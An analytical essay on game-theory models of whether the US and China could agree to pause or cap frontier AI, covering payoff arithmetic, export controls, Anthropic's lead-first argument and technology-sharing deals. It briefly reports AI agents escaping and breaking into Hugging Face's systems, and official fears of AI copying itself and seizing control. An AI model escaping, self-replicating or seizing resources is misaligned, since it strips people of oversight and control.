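Several recent papers model whether two rivals who fear a race would stop racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, concludes that adding cumulative risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for rivals to stop. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing, which is perfectly safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its chance of winning.

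Suppose the leader would win with a chance of 0.7 if both states made the same choice, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Their formulas then give three ranges, depending on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is:

- Below about 2.6 times, the only stable outcome is a race.
- Between 2.6 and 4.9 times, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable.
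- Above 4.9 times, the leader would pause even if the follower raced, and the follower would then pause too.

The follower is harder to persuade here, whereas the leader is harder to persuade in the shared example, because the limits differ. A mutual pause in this model leaves the leader with its 0.7 chance of winning, while an equal cap takes away its advantage. The danger has to be great enough to persuade whichever country the terms disadvantage.

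Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar middle range in a model where two companies observe each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Whenever the best AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both companies' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and the model's racing strategy is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. In between, the companies may either race or "pace", which means keeping AI level with safety research.

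In the simplest version of the model, two tied companies do better by pacing if the annual rate of disaster exceeds the profit growth that pacing gives up. If profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and by 10% with pacing, a disaster rate above 10% a year would make pacing the better choice. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They note that players who cared about harm to society as well as their own profits would find pacing easier to sustain.

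Two governments can both prefer a mutual pause and still race because neither trusts the other to stop. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Inspections might solve it, but more alarming forecasts won't necessarily do so. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing AI development is harder to sustain when companies can keep new capabilities secret for a while.

A country may need to see a higher risk of catastrophe to keep a limit than to sign one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, considers a country that could break a mutual pause and be certain of getting superintelligence first. If, compared with pausing, the loss from catastrophe equals the gain from winning, the country keeps to the pause only if it puts the risk above 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold falls to 10%. In the shared example, where catastrophe is no worse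 than losing, a country sure of winning by cheating would keep an equal cap only if it put the risk above 47.5%, although the leader would have signed at 25%.

### What governments and researchers have said

China's official documents describe the danger explicitly. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a safety framework issued under the country's internet regulator in September 2024 said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

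These statements call for safeguards but do not commit China to slowing down. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models threatened China's critical infrastructure. A government with that fear might respond by building stronger AI of its own.

That month, Amodei publicly called for a worldwide slowdown that would include China. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The Straits Times reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Anthropic's appeals a "Cold War" tactic.

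The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to talk, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The think tank suspects that the Party worries more about an American company rushing out a model than about a Chinese one doing so. This is an outsider's inference from a group that favours talks, but it fits one condition that China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published before the talks, which was to separate a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition.

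Unofficial contacts suggest more agreement among experts. A contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that Chinese and American specialists have quietly continued to discuss loss of control and that many on both sides have similar concerns.

The American government has said less about losing control of AI. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in talks on AI, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this is a claim about China's behaviour. An official who was terrified of AI but did not trust China to pause could say it, and so could one who simply wanted to win. The Center for American Progress also sees both possibilities.

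The Trump administration has nevertheless been willing to restrict American models for the sake of security. The think tank describes a secret system that amounts to licensing advanced American models, and export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. The agenda Bessent previewed for the talks focused on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Better security at home could address much of that danger without any limit on training, so the danger worsens the alternative to a deal less than a fear of losing control of AI would. Trump and Xi met on 24 September, and analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that competition still overshadowed the shared risk.

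Researchers and companies have been much blunter. In October 2025 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

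The American public is worried too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. The respondents were members of the public, not the officials who would negotiate a cap, and people who worry about AI may still be unwilling to accept parity with China.

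Roussel and colleagues see a rising trend in such polls and in government action, which they think may bring a pause closer to states' self-interest. However, much of their evidence on governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order that developers share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. An election can change a government's perception of risk in either direction.

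### Why a government might still race

Officials may not believe the estimates. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts the "diffuse and uncertain" danger of an AI takeover with the concrete danger of a deal that lets a rival cripple your economy. The essay also argues that China probably doesn't see itself as losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The example supports this, since a leader with a 0.6 chance of winning would accept an equal cap when the risk is only 12.5%. But the reply doesn't address the objection that the danger of a takeover is diffuse.

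Evidence from real incidents might persuade both sides that a race is dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, thinks showing Chinese officials what happened could influence them. *Planned Obsolescence*, a newsletter by an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, argues that opening up AI research would help experts agree on which practices are dangerous. But that openness is hard to get before a deal because of what the United States would give up.

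Leaders may also want to win badly enough to accept the risk. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could decide whether an individual ruler dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The essay's author doubted that government leaders were thinking about this. The reader expected them to start around the time they began to take extinction seriously, so the prize would become more valuable to them just as they recognized the danger. But the reader also thought a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the loser, and a leader who accepts that will find losing the race easier to bear than a catastrophe.

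Other officials may expect researchers to solve safety during the race. Kokotajlo thinks this would take far more than a few months, and that even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. Officials who are more optimistic may still have reason to pace, because Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research moves quickly, a government gives up less by waiting for it.

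A shared danger also doesn't settle what each side gets from a deal. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that access to American research would attract Beijing to Plan A but is the term Washington is most likely to reject, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. Greater danger does widen the range of terms both sides could accept. At a 40% risk, the leader in the example would accept as little as 37 and the follower as little as 13, leaving 45 to argue over. The follower would still reject a frozen ten-to-one advantage.

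### How a deal could come about

Kokotajlo's account begins with a few more years of ordinary progress, in which AI companies grow richer, AI agents disrupt more jobs, and AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 US election. The next president then has several options, including the deal, which is Plan A. Under Plan C, the race with China continues, but the United States uses part of its lead to work on safeguards. Under Plan D, for "default", the companies keep racing as fast as they can.

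In *Introducing Plan A*, a series of alarming incidents convinces the American government that it has lost control of the situation, but its analysts insist that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it. So the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is behind in the race.

The president's decision is the weakest step in the scenario. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the government does what the authors recommend. A Semafor columnist thought the scenario read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The authors don't expect this outcome either, and put its odds at 5 to 20%.

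Kokotajlo imagines that the cooperation would resemble the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact, adjusting plans as they went, even while the two countries spied on each other. The comparison shows that rivals can work together closely without much trust. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when that alliance formed, so Soviet leaders could see the danger without having to predict it.

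Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he believes Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. The risk is that China would catch up, which Scher and colleagues thought would take about six months. If Kokotajlo is right, China would have much more trouble pulling ahead after catching up, and Bessent's reason for refusing to pause would be much weaker.

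## The view that the United States should widen its lead before bargaining

Dario Amodei also wants American AI companies to slow down before China has agreed to anything, but only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies allows, so he wants a longer lead. Anthropic, the company he runs, has pressed the US government to keep advanced chips out of China, and argues that the United States will get better terms from China if it is far ahead. On this view, export controls help prepare for a deal as well as win the race.

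The argument is that a longer lead would give the United States time to slow down alone, leave China with a worse alternative to a deal, and win the United States better terms. In the shared example, each of these three claims holds up to a point, but not all of them make a compute cap easier to agree on. Slowing down alone also uses up the lead that is supposed to win the better terms.

### What Amodei and Anthropic have proposed

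Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its own successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in this order, so he isn't telling Washington to delay talks until its lead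 has grown.

Training would continue under this plan, but companies would take longer to make each model safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he writes that any slowdown is "limited by the lead" American companies have over China, in a passage that *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes in order to attack. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to take risks that American companies avoid and, if nothing went wrong, to be able to "militarily dominate democracies".

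To protect the lead, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wants it to prevent smuggling, remote use of data centres abroad, and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) comes closest to presenting export controls as preparation for a deal. It describes one future in which Washington closes the loopholes in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and another in which the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". It expects safety talks to go best when the American lead is large, and expects a commanding lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. A similar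 argument appears in a written answer to a House committee (US Congress, 2025), which lists stronger export controls first among the ways to advance international norms for AI.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, was less interested in talks. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He wanted America's lead to be as large as possible. He discussed only one deal with Beijing, which would trade advanced American technology for licences to buy Chinese rare earths and magnets, and he thought China wanted to trap America in it.

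None of the three documents proposes a compute cap or a pause with China. Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), he thinks any international agreement would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating wouldn't be catastrophic. Shultz reports that the only treaty Amodei would call achievable in a CBS interview was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

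Anthropic doubts anything broader mostly because of the risk of cheating. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Citing Amodei in favour of a later compute cap therefore takes his argument further than he does.

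### Time to slow down alone

Anthropic argues that a close race discourages caution. If Chinese companies are just behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models with fewer checks, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. In May it put the American lead at several months or more, which may be too short to allow the year or two Amodei hopes for.

However, the United States can use its lead only once. If it were 18 months ahead and used all of that lead to slow down while China kept going, the two countries would be level, and in the race that Anthropic wants to avoid.

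Suppose a longer lead raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8. If the leader keeps racing, its alternative to a deal is worth 59 and the follower's is worth 11. Now suppose the leader spends the extra lead on safety instead. Its chance of winning returns to 0.7, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 20% to 10%:

- Leader: 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 58
- Follower: 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 22

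Without a deal, the leader is almost as well off as before, but it has doubled the value of the follower's alternative. Nash's solution now gives the leader 65.5, instead of the 71.5 it would have had by keeping its lead. The surplus also shrinks from 25 to 15, because much of a cap's value came from reducing danger, and the leader has already halved the danger by itself. This makes the race safer but leaves the two governments with less to gain from a treaty.

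Whether the leader would slow down depends on how much it fears a catastrophe. With these numbers, it would very slightly prefer to keep racing. If it thought a catastrophe was as bad as winning is good (−100), slowing down would be worth 48 to it and racing only 39. A longer lead gives a government that fears a catastrophe more room to be careful, but a government that mainly fears losing to China may keep its lead rather than use it to slow down.

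American companies also compete with each other. Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for the race to the bottom, and Karpf agrees with him on this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). OpenAI would threaten Anthropic's business just as much if every Chinese company were two years behind. So the lead over China gives American companies time to slow down only if they slow down together, and Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

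### A worse alternative for China

Chip controls reduce China's chance of winning, so China should settle for less. But they improve the American alternative to a deal by as much as they worsen China's, so the surplus stays at 25. The controls make China keener on a deal and the United States less keen.

Controls can also make the race more expensive for China, because its companies have to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make worse ones at home. If this raises the follower's cost of racing from 5 to 9, its alternative falls to 7 without any matching gain for the leader, and the surplus grows from 25 to 29. This is the example's best support for using export controls to prepare for a deal.

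Using export controls to raise the follower's costs works only if the deal removes the extra cost. If the controls stayed in place afterwards, the follower would still bear the additional 4, the agreement would be worth 91 instead of 95, and the surplus would be back at 25. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". That protects the American lead, but the controls give China no additional reason to agree if agreeing won't get them lifted. Anthropic writes about leverage without saying what it would offer Beijing in return for cooperation.

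A government whose alternative to a deal is bad enough may also look for a different alternative. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report suggesting that China might move against Taiwan before the lead became permanent.

### Better terms and a higher minimum

Anthropic is right that a longer lead should improve the leader's terms. The table shows the terms under Nash's bargaining solution for each version of a longer lead discussed so far.

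| Situation | Alternatives (leader, follower) | Surplus | Nash's terms (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 51, 19 | 25 | 63.5, 31.5 |
| Longer lead, kept | 59, 11 | 25 | 71.5, 23.5 |
| Longer lead, spent on safety | 58, 22 | 15 | 65.5, 29.5 |
| Longer lead, kept, with costly controls that a deal would lift | 59, 7 | 29 | 73.5, 21.5 |

The leader also demands more before it will sign. In the original example, an equal cap fell 3.5 short of the leader's minimum. Once the leader's chance of winning reaches 0.8, the same cap falls 11.5 short. Plan A's shares of compute in 2040, worth about 60 to the leader, are barely acceptable at 0.8 and unacceptable at 0.82.

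A wider lead makes other deals possible. Once the leader's chance of winning passed about 0.83, the follower would accept a cap that it rejects in the original example, one that freezes a ten-to-one advantage in chips. An American who wants a treaty that keeps the United States ahead therefore has some reason to wait. Anyone who wants something close to parity has reason to want talks to start before the lead grows.

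But waiting is risky. Suppose the leader could sign now for a payoff of 63.5, or keep racing until its chance of winning reached 0.8 and then sign for 71.5. It should sign now if the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime is above about 11%, and counting the downsides of the extra racing would lower that threshold. The more seriously Washington takes Amodei's forecast for the next 6 to 12 months, the less it should favor delay.

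The lead might also shrink. If the leader's chance of winning were equally likely to rise to 0.8 or fall to 0.6, its average share under Nash's solution would still be 63.5, so it would gain nothing by waiting even if waiting were safe. By July 2026, Anthropic was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

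It is also unclear when the United States would be far enough ahead to start bargaining. Chhabra wanted the largest lead possible, and in Anthropic's favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Bauschard asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. If a longer lead always brings better terms, a negotiator always has a reason to put off the talks for another year.

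Anthropic would probably answer that time is short anyway, since it expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks the chance to secure a lead may soon pass. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions this deadline, noting that in January 2025 Amodei expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. A slip of a year or two is small for such a forecast, but it would matter to a government that had timed its diplomacy around the forecast.

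### Beijing's response

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The phrase "Cold War script" in the headline is a paraphrase. Global Times carried the ministry's comments and interviewed three Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead.

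That accurately describes what Amodei wants. It isn't a contradiction in the bargaining models, because a party can do better by worsening its rival's alternative before making an offer. But real governments also care about how an offer came about. Chinese officials who saw a deal as a reward for American pressure might refuse 23.5 and take 11, much as people in ultimatum games turn down money they consider an insult. Shultz similarly complains that Amodei is inflaming tensions with the country America most needs to work with on AI safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the aggressive American approach could lead to conflict and upend progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

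The ministry's statement is weak evidence that Beijing would refuse a deal, since the ministry had reason to sound defiant whatever Beijing was prepared to accept. The two governments have cooperated to some extent with export controls in place. In November Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. However, a hotline requires very little of either country, and Beijing might react differently to a cap that locked in an American advantage.

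Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, another of the researchers in Global Times, noted that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, although he is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. This interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims about China against other sources, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of a longer lead.

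### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Some critics say that export controls push China to make its own advanced chips sooner. If they are right, controls worsen China's alternative to a deal for a few years, then improve it. Brussels Report, a commentary site, finds the record of such restrictions "not exactly reassuring". It cites a December 2025 Reuters report that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype of a machine for making cutting-edge chips, something the United States had spent years trying to prevent.

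Anthropic replies that there is little evidence China will soon challenge American and allied chipmaking. Beijing launched its main self-sufficiency programmes years before the controls, and Chinese companies still can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own.

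The executive presumably wanted the chips, so this opinion isn't neutral. Beijing already wanted independence when the programmes began, before the controls, but their age doesn't show how much harder it has tried since. Still, a prototype is a long way from a factory that makes millions of chips. The evidence favours Anthropic's position for the next few years but is much less informative about the 2030s.

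For bargaining, the timing could matter more than the final result. If the leader's chance of winning is 0.8 while controls work and falls to 0.6 once China can make its own chips, the leader's share under Nash's solution drops from 71.5 to 55.5. An official who expects controls to wear off should want to negotiate while they still work. Chhabra would rather make them last, and he considers chipmaking equipment the most durable leverage the United States has. China can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but it would find it exceptionally difficult to make a full set of the machines itself.

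### Whether any slowdown hands China the lead

Other critics think Amodei is too willing to slow down. The Patriot Post quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who warned in August 2026 that delaying American models "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. It also quotes President Trump, who said after Amodei's essay appeared that "whoever wins AI wins". The article itself objects that the plan requires the United States to hold back before it can know that China will do the same.

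Amodei's main reply is that the United States has better ways to stay ahead than rushing. When critics said that state AI laws would give China the lead, he answered that the real danger was filling Chinese data centres with American chips. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's November essay argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and backs three bills that would tighten control of chips, including the Chip Security Act. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches the same conclusion from the size of the American advantage in compute, which it puts at about ten to one.

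Another reply is Kokotajlo's point that an American slowdown would also slow China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. *America First*, an essay that calls the United States the only country able to produce a frontier model, goes further by asking whether the country could pace AI without China's agreement.

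In the example, a leader in that position could keep its 0.8 chance of winning and still cut the risk of catastrophe to 10%. Having no deal would then be worth 67 to the leader and 13 to the follower, and the surplus would be 15. The two could still agree on a cap, but the leader would refuse one that gave it less than about 70% of the value. If the United States can safely slow down by itself, it needs a treaty with China much less.

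Amodei's proposal to stop distillation complicates the argument for widening the lead before bargaining. If Chinese companies could no longer learn from American models, they would probably fall further behind at first. But their progress would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them.

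## The view that a deal depends on the size of the gap

Anthropic expects China to be easier to bargain with once the American lead is larger. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an AI race in which the leader can share technology with the follower in return for a promise to stop racing. In this model, a larger lead does not always make a deal easier. When the stakes are high, the two can sometimes agree only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares civilian nuclear know-how with countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

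### The race and the deal

Two states each start with a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader has more. The race then goes in rounds:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It may also cause an accident, which hurts both states.
3. If a discovery takes a state past a certain threshold, that state gets "transformative AI" and wins. Neither state knows where the threshold is until one of them crosses it.
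4. If the race is still on, the state with more knowledge may share some of it.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The two states split the benefit of discoveries they both know about, and the leader keeps all the benefit of those only it knows about. After the race, the winner receives a benefit and the loser suffers a loss in every later round.

Without a deal, either both states do research until one wins, or the follower gives up for good once it has fallen too far behind. Under the deal, the follower does no research. The leader continues, and each time it makes a discovery it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. It doesn't have to share after the last discovery, the one that gives it transformative AI. If the leader fails to share, or the follower does any research, both go back to racing and never cooperate again, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.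 Nobody else enforces the deal, so in every round each state has to prefer keeping it to breaking it.

The leader gains certainty that it will win, and the follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the follower receives only technology the leader has already tested.

### When a wider gap helps

Suppose ordinary discoveries are worth little. A follower that is far behind has almost no chance of winning, and its discoveries don't cover the cost of making them, so it stops even if the leader offers nothing. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect.

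If discoveries are worth somewhat more, a distant follower would keep doing research for the discoveries themselves. The leader may still share technology to get the follower to stop, provided accidents are harmful enough. The leader would almost certainly have won anyway, so its reason for sharing is safety.

In both situations a wide enough gap prevents a race, which supports the case for extending the American lead. But AI companies sell their models long before they have anything transformative. A Chinese company certain it would never reach superintelligence first could still earn a lot from a better chatbot or robot. The Hopeless Laggard effect fails when ordinary discoveries are that valuable and the leader isn't worried enough about accidents to invest in preventing them.

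### Too close and too far

Stafford and Trager work through a case of this kind. In each round, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery that extends the frontier has a 10% chance of being the decisive one. With only the leader doing research, the race would last 25 rounds on average. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a round, so sharing one costs the leader 0.45 a round and gives the follower the same amount. The winner gets 1 a round and the loser pays 4. The states then make these choices:

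| Gap in knowledge | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Races | Would accept the deal |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Accepts the deal |
| 3 or more | Would accept the deal | Races |

At a gap of 1, the follower needs only a little luck to move ahead, so it won't trade its chance at the prize for a supply of older technology. At a gap of 3, the follower is unlikely to catch up, so the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself and risk losing the prize.

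Surprisingly, raising the stakes can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's cost from 4 to 1, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap because it no longer feared losing enough. More valuable ordinary discoveries make a deal harder because they give both states more reason to break it, and if the discoveries are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap. So as AI products become more profitable, the range of gaps at which the two states could make this deal should shrink.

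The case shows that a middle range can exist, but it doesn't show where the United States and China stand relative to it. A gap of 2 doesn't correspond to any number of months, and the result depends on numbers nobody has measured for the real race.

### Why sharing technology can work where cash fails

A leader could offer money instead. If it paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and continue racing. If it paid in instalments, the follower would fall further behind with each round it sat out, so the leader would have less and less reason to keep paying.

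The shared example illustrates how this goes wrong. Suppose the follower stops, the leader goes on alone, and the risk of catastrophe halves to 10%. Developing AI alone is worth 85 to the leader (0.9 × 100 − 5) and racing is worth 51, so the leader would pay up to 34 for the follower to stop. The follower would want at least 19, so they can agree on a payment. But suppose the follower then stays stopped until the leader would have a 0.9 chance of winning a resumed race. Racing is now worth 67 to the leader, so it won't pay more than 18, which is less than the 19 the follower could have had by racing from the start.

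A follower that expects the leader to stop paying once it falls too far behind will go back to racing before then. The leader, expecting this, will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so neither signs at the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant. The follower can still resume the race with the same chance as before, so the leader keeps its reason to pay.

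Stafford and Trager find that cash instalments break down when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off. If discoveries are slow, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the follower. In some cases, cash works when sharing technology doesn't.

They also mention that the leader could let the follower use its technology without explaining how it works, for example by selling access to a model over the internet. American officials would find this much easier to accept than handing over research. But it has the same weakness as cash, because a country that only rents American models doesn't learn to build its own, and Washington could cut off the service once China had fallen far enough behind.

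Most proposals for sharing AI are aimed at countries other than China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes that a share of AI resources and technology could attract states that are not at the forefront. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Trump administration officials have emphasised promoting American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. They want to share AI to compete with countries like China, so giving China American research in exchange for a deal would reverse that policy.

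An essay in Lawfare goes further than Stafford and Trager and points out that copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so a leader that shared its best model would let its rival catch up instantly. If both countries did this every time, neither could win the race. In Stafford and Trager's deal, by contrast, the leader stays ahead and keeps the decisive discovery. Full sharing would remove the follower's reason to race, but the leader would have to give up its chance to win.

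### Deals without good monitoring

The basic model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption in two extensions.

In the first case, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It can't use its secret discoveries openly, and an accident would reveal the research. Sometimes the follower would still gain more by cheating, so the leader refuses the deal from the start. But if transformative AI is many rounds away, or accidents are likely or damaging, the follower does better by complying, even though nobody can monitor it.

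In the second extension, the follower can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader has to share one unit on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but it can break down if the leader goes too long without a discovery. The leader then has nothing left to share, and the follower can't tell whether it is unlucky or dishonest.

These results are encouraging for a compute cap, since inspectors would miss some chips. They are weaker evidence if transformative AI is close, because a secret programme would then have a better chance of reaching it before anyone noticed.

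### Whether rivals should know the gap

The two governments also have to know roughly how large the gap is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how this knowledge changes the risks that rivals take. In the model, each state has some research capability and can make its technology safer by giving up some performance, which lowers its chance of winning the race. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would affect everyone.

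When both states know the size of the gap, they take fewer precautions the smaller it is. The effect is strongest if the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory. Suppose full safety reduces performance by 1 unit, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0.1 to the loser. A leader that is 0.9 ahead can choose full safety and still win. One that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster if it wins. If the states are tied, neither takes any precautions.

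Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which all states' capabilities are public with one in which each state knows only its own. Public knowledge is usually safer because it stops weak states from taking desperate risks to compete with rivals they can't catch. Secrecy is safer when small leads decide the race, as the researchers expect in its final stages.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented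 this race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

Openness had the opposite effect when the two rivals were close. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations. They also concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

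In talks about compute, exchanging data could reveal that the two governments are nearly tied. If Amodei is right about how dangerous AI could become within a year, the race may already be at the stage where revealing a near tie would do the most harm. But the states in this model can't make agreements. Stafford and Trager argue that information becomes more useful when they can, because each state can then make its own restraint depend on the other's. It would therefore be safer for the two governments to exchange details of their capabilities when they agree on limits than months beforehand.

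Knowing that a rival has stopped is different from knowing how good its AI is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that would each stop for good if the other did. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news generally helps, but when the companies only moderately trust each other, speeding it up can at first make things worse, because a company that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

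### Applying the model to compute caps

Stafford and Trager's model doesn't include compute. A state either does research or doesn't, so the model can't represent a smaller training run or a limit on chips. More importantly, their deal stops only the follower. The leader continues to transformative AI, and Stafford and Trager assume its victory is safe. Someone who fears losing control of AI would probably not consider this a pause. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban on some research might be better for humanity.

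The follower refuses the deal at a small gap because it would be giving up a good chance of winning. A compute cap that binds both countries doesn't have to require this, and the mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model doesn't require it either. With the settings used earlier, that pause is stable between equally matched states once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This threshold ratio rises to 2.6 when the leader's chance of winning is 0.7 and to 3.7 when it is 0.9. At 0.9, the leader would pause and the follower would race to catch up if the ratio were between about 1.0 and 3.7.

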